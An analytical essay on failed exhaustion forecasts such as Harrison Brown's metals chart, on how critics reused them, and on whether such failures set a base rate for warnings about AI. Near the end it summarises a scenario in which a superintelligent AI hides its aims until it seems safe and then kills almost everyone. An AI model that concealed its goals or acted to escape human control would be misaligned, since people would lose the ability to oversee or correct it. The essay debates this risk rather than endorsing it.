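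In that article Bailey gave copper's date as "shortly after 2000" and wrote that none of this had happened. By the spring of 2000, five of the six dates had passed, but copper's had not. In a speech printed as Reason's *State of the World* (2001), he changed this to "by 2000", which made the copper forecast already false. He used "by 2000" again in his 2004 testimony to a House subcommittee, then returned to "shortly after 2000" in 2020. The changes suggest that Bailey was paraphrasing the chart loosely.

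Bailey drew a broader lesson in his testimony than in the article. He told the subcommittee that scientists go wrong because they are ignorant of economics and think of people as "more clever herds of deer". Deer die when their food runs out, he argued, but people start producing more. He urged legislators to be slow to act on alleged environmental crises and to hold forecasters to account for past failures. His explanation of why scientists go wrong fits the 1970 dates fairly well, but not Brown's earlier work, which was largely about how industry could produce metals from poorer rock.

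The economist Walter Williams used the chart to make a harsher accusation. In *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been* (2017), he considered how far people should trust today's environmentalists and concluded that "hoodwinking Americans" was part of their agenda. A wrong forecast is not evidence of dishonesty, and Williams gave no evidence that Brown was dishonest. He also left out Bailey's remark that the chart "looked at metal reserves", the only clue to how Brown had reached his dates.

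Mark Perry, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, turned Bailey's article into a numbered list that he posted each Earth Day. Brown is number 15 in *18 Spectacularly Wrong Predictions* (2018), a reprint by the Foundation for Economic Education. Perry told readers to remember the list when they heard warnings about rising seas and temperatures. Eagle Forum (2025), a conservative group, reprinted the list for Earth Day's fifty-fifth anniversary. Both versions keep Bailey's slip "the humanity" and his description of Brown as a scientist "at the National Academy of Sciences", although Brown worked at Caltech. The 2025 version also repeats Perry's 2018 statement that American carbon emissions were at their lowest "last year".

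None of these versions mentions that Brown's article was about recycling or includes the phrase about future reserves that Bailey quoted in 2020. They repeat Bailey's own forecast from 2000 that metals would be even cheaper by 2030. That looks doubtful for copper, which cost about 1,800 dollars a tonne in 2000, or roughly 3,400 in today's money. The record price of January 2026 was more than four times the inflation-adjusted figure.

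The argument continued after Ehrlich died in March 2026. Bailey's obituary in Reason called him a reverse Cassandra, whose false prophecies people believed. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) rejected free-market writers' conclusion from Simon's win that markets solve such problems and governments need not intervene.

### Were the forecasts conditional warnings?

Defenders of the 1970 predictions can reply that many were warnings about what would happen if nobody acted. The biologist George Wald, for example, gave civilisation 15 to 30 years "unless immediate action is taken". Williams and Perry both print that clause and still count the prediction as a failure, though governments did act on pollution in the following years. The reply doesn't work for others on the lists, such as Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs".

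Bailey answered the claim that the warnings worked by arguing that activists put themselves at the head of trends that have already started. He noted that soot and other particles in American air fell by 25 percent between 1960 and 1970, before the Clean Air Act. But he also partly credited government emissions targets for later improvements. His evidence shows that the warnings of 1970 can't have started the trend, though they may have helped it continue.

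Whether the defence works for Brown's chart depends on what the condition was. If he meant that the metals would run out unless people used less of them, he was wrong, because copper use kept growing and copper did not run out. If he meant that they would run out unless someone found new reserves, he was right, but the warning was of little use, because mining companies routinely find new reserves. The defence is much stronger for the explicitly conditional warnings in his 1954 book.

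## Do failed exhaustion forecasts give a base rate for other predictions of doom?

Writers now cite failures like these to argue against warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the American opinion site Issues & Insights, responds to a claim by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It cites Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation and President Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s.

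The argument has two premises:

1. Past predictions of catastrophe failed.
2. The new prediction is of the same kind.

The argument is that a new prediction of doom is probably wrong because earlier ones failed. Forecasters call the earlier predictions a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The share that came true is the *base rate*, a starting estimate of the chance that the new prediction will come true. Insurers reason this way when they set a driver's premium from the accident records of similar drivers.

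### Counting the failures

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2). None of Brown's six metals ran out, so s is 0, n is 6, and the next such forecast has a 1/8 chance of coming true. But all six dates seem to come from one method. If they count as a single trial, n is 1 and the chance is 1/3. Applying the rule to Mark Perry's list of 18 failed predictions gives 1/20.

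The rule also assumes that before the first trial, every chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. With no trials, it therefore puts the chance that a given prediction of doom is right at 1/2, which is absurd. If someone instead starts at 1 percent, as if 98 earlier forecasts had already failed, the chance after n further failures is 1/(n + 100).

| What counts as one trial | Failures | Laplace's rule | Starting from 1 percent |
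|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's method | 1 | 33% | 0.99% |
| Each of Brown's metals | 6 | 12.5% | 0.94% |
| Each entry on Perry's list | 18 | 5% | 0.85% |

People who already think catastrophes are rare therefore learn very little from the list.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but the same mistake about reserves probably spoiled all six of Brown's dates. Perry's list has a milder form of this problem, since most of its entries date from around 1970 and several are Ehrlich's. As a rough correction, n trials with a correlation of r between them carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 18 forecasts would count as about two, and Laplace's rule would give a probability of roughly one in four.

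A bigger problem is that Perry chose the entries because they had failed. If 100 scientists had issued warnings in 1970 and 80 had been right, he could still have found 18 failures among the other 20. The list omits Brown's correct forecast of the American oil peak, as well as the warnings that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, as happened in 2005, and that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, as happened in 2020. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to choose the forecasts before knowing how they turned out.

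### Are the predictions of the same kind?

If someone divided today's lithium reserves by yearly production and announced the date when lithium would run out, the failure of Brown's chart would be an excellent reason to ignore the forecast, because it would repeat his method and his mistake. His failure is a weaker reason to dismiss a prediction the more its method differs from his.

The predictions in the editorial make different kinds of claims. Ehrlich said that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. Coxon said that AI *can* kill everyone, and the line quoted from Greta Thunberg is conditional, with an "unless" in it. Ehrlich's forecast failed when the famine didn't come, but Coxon's statement could be true even if everyone survives the decade.

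The predicted outcomes also differ in how easily an economy could recover from them. If tin had run out in 1990, manufacturers would still have had scrap tin, other metals, and factories to use them in, and the rest of the economy could have repaired the damage. A collapse of civilisation would destroy the means of repair, which was Brown's main worry in 1954. The survival of the metals trade is good evidence that a working economy can adapt to scarcity, but much weaker evidence about events that would stop the economy from working.

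### What a warning adds

A warning can be informative even if most warnings are false. Suppose that 1 percent of possible dangers turn into disasters, and that experts warn of 80 percent of the real disasters and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 dangers, 100 are real, and experts warn of 80 of them. They also warn of 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 80 of their 2,060 warnings are right, or about 4 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the same answer:

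P(disaster | warning) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

These experts' warnings would be wrong 96 percent of the time, and a critic could list many failures. But a warning would still raise the estimated risk from 1 percent to 4 percent, and the absence of one would lower it to about 0.25 percent.

How much a warning should raise the estimate depends on how much more often experts warn of real disasters than of dangers that turn out to be harmless. If they warned of 80 percent of both, a warning would leave an estimate of 1 percent unchanged. We can't work out the difference from a list of failed warnings, because it leaves out the correct warnings and all the dangers that nobody warned about.

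### Evidence missing from the record

Historians would find no human extinction in the record however large the risk had been, because nobody would have survived to write about it. The absence of extinctions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This problem doesn't affect famines or metal shortages, because many people survive to record them.

Near-misses can partly fill the gap. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer alarm about incoming American missiles was false. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* (2024), calls this probably the closest humanity has come to annihilation in 300,000 years. He finds it odd that this happened only 41 years before he wrote, if the present is an ordinary time. One incident is weak evidence, and people know far more about recent near-misses than ancient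 ones. But it suggests that we can infer little from a long record of survival about dangers that are only decades old.

Successful warnings can also look like false alarms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed a treaty two years later to cut production of the gases. The treaty stopped the damage from growing, so the worst never happened, and someone carelessly compiling a list of failed predictions could include the warning.

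Defenders of a failed forecast can abuse this excuse, so they should have to show that people acted and that the action prevented the predicted outcome. Brown's chart fails that test because the world's total copper use kept growing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller collects failed predictions of war, including a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and Hans Morgenthau's claim in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Both were wrong, but the next European war did come and killed tens of millions of people. Mueller also agrees with a newspaper editorial that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to, which counts against Morgenthau's claim. But if people survived because of restraint, the record is reassuring about AI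 only if they restrain AI as well.

### The sceptic's replies

False alarms can do serious harm. The journalist Demsas recalls in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) that Ehrlich wanted to press India to sterilise men who he thought had enough children, and wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments. A 4 percent risk can justify a minor precaution, but not every precaution. At those odds, even a measure that always works is worth taking only if the disaster would do about 26 times as much harm as the measure. Almost any measure against extinction would pass that test, so sceptics are right to ask where the 4 percent came from.

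They can also argue that experts repeatedly underrate adaptation. Brown, in his chart, and Ehrlich, in his famine forecasts, gave too little weight to what people would do once a shortage began. If experts who make this mistake warn of 60 percent of harmless dangers instead of 20 percent, their warning should raise a risk estimate of 1 percent only to about 1.3 percent. This argument is the best use of the failed forecasts because it identifies a specific mistake that a new forecaster might be repeating.

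Readers can therefore fairly ask a new forecaster why people won't adapt this time. A forecaster who can't explain this has a weak case, although the mistakes of earlier experts don't refute the new forecast.

### The argument applied to AI

Critics of AI warnings tend to cite Ehrlich. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that building superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), traces present-day AI forecasts back through *The Limits to Growth* to *The Population Bomb*. He thinks computer models make such forecasts look more objective than they are. Neither Recht nor Mueller names Harrison Brown, who seems to have dropped out of this debate, though his mistake still comes up through Carter's warning about proven reserves.

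Alexander examined a cruder version of the argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). It holds that people once feared coffee would ruin society, coffee turned out to be harmless, and so fears about AI are also mistaken. Alexander had trouble finding a principle that would connect the two. One false panic shows only that panics can be false, which nobody denies. Showing that most technologies turn out well would require a count of technologies, and AI could still be an exception. The Second World War is a counterexample to the claim that predicted mass deaths never happen.

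Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class, and so no base rate. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast this with asteroids, where scientists can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth from thousands of small impacts. Their argument undermines lists of failed forecasts as well as confident predictions of doom. If nothing in the past resembles extinction from AI closely enough, failed metal forecasts can't show that it is unlikely.

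Without a reference class or a tested theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent.

A good record can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is better, but showing this would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, which averages squared errors.

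Survival won't settle the question quickly either. Mueller jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can say they were 90 percent right. Someone who gave 10 percent assigned survival a probability of 0.9, and someone who gave 0.01 percent assigned it 0.9999, so ten years of survival would favour the second person by only 1.11 to 1.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers, and add that restrictions would probably increase the risk. The first claim follows from their view that whoever wants to limit freedom must justify doing so. The second is itself a judgement about extinction risk, so it needs the kind of evidence they say is missing.

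People also disagree about how much evidence a warning from AI experts adds. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. If companies warned of extinction only to advertise their products, they would do so whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings would not be evidence of it. Alexander argues against this explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey largely answers the charge that the warnings are advertising, but academics can share a mistaken assumption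 as easily as employees can.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the opposite direction from Brown's. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 90 billion dollars in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached 100 billion by July. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium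 Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Not every error was in that direction. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within a few years, and in one of its endings AI exterminates humanity. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to about 75 percent.

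Many of the forecasts that Todd scored come from a panel that recorded them in advance, so they avoid the selection problem in Perry's list. But they are far from independent, because many of the misses stem from a single trend that moved faster than most people expected.

A simple count of failed forecasts proves little, as the sceptics' own failures show. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander says that Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and was wrong each time. By Laplace's rule, those three failures give Pinker a 1/5 chance of being right next time. That would be a poor reason to dismiss his current arguments, just as Ehrlich's failures are a poor reason to dismiss Alexander's.

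Todd's review scores progress, not catastrophe. The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is roughly the chance that very powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose someone had put these at 30 and 5 percent, which gives 1.5 percent. If faster progress raises the first figure to 60 percent, the result doubles to 3 percent. But Todd's scores don't help determine whether the 5 percent figure is far too high or too low.

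### What would correct an AI failure?

Metal shortages largely corrected themselves, because everyone could see prices rising and anyone who could ease a shortage could profit from doing so. The correction took years, but a partial failure along the way only made metal expensive.

Some of this should work for AI. Customers don't want products that ignore instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI controllable. Small accidents can reveal faults before large ones happen. These pressures give us good reason to expect people to fix many ordinary failures, and anyone who leaves them out of a forecast repeats Ehrlich's mistake.

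The difficult case is a failure that gives no early signal. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, describes the ending of AI 2027 in which a superintelligent AI waits until it appears to be safe, brings great prosperity, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This would be like the price of copper falling until the day the copper ran out. Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) calls most such scenarios preposterous. Whether he is right depends on whether AI could conceal its aims that well and whether people could stop it afterwards, and we can't settle either question from the history of metal prices.

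Ozone depletion is a closer comparison to AI risk than copper scarcity is, because the damage had no market price and the people who caused it didn't suffer most of the harm. Correcting it took scientific measurement, a treaty and substitutes for the gases responsible, and the damage built up slowly enough for all of these to happen. There might be much less time to correct harm from AI.

The incentives also differ. No company wanted copper to run out, and many could profit by preventing it. Recht observes that AI companies are spending enormous sums to build the systems that AI 2027 describes, and he calls such scenarios "design documents, not forecasts". He overstates the point when he says that technologists want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, but he is right that companies have a financial incentive to build more powerful AI.
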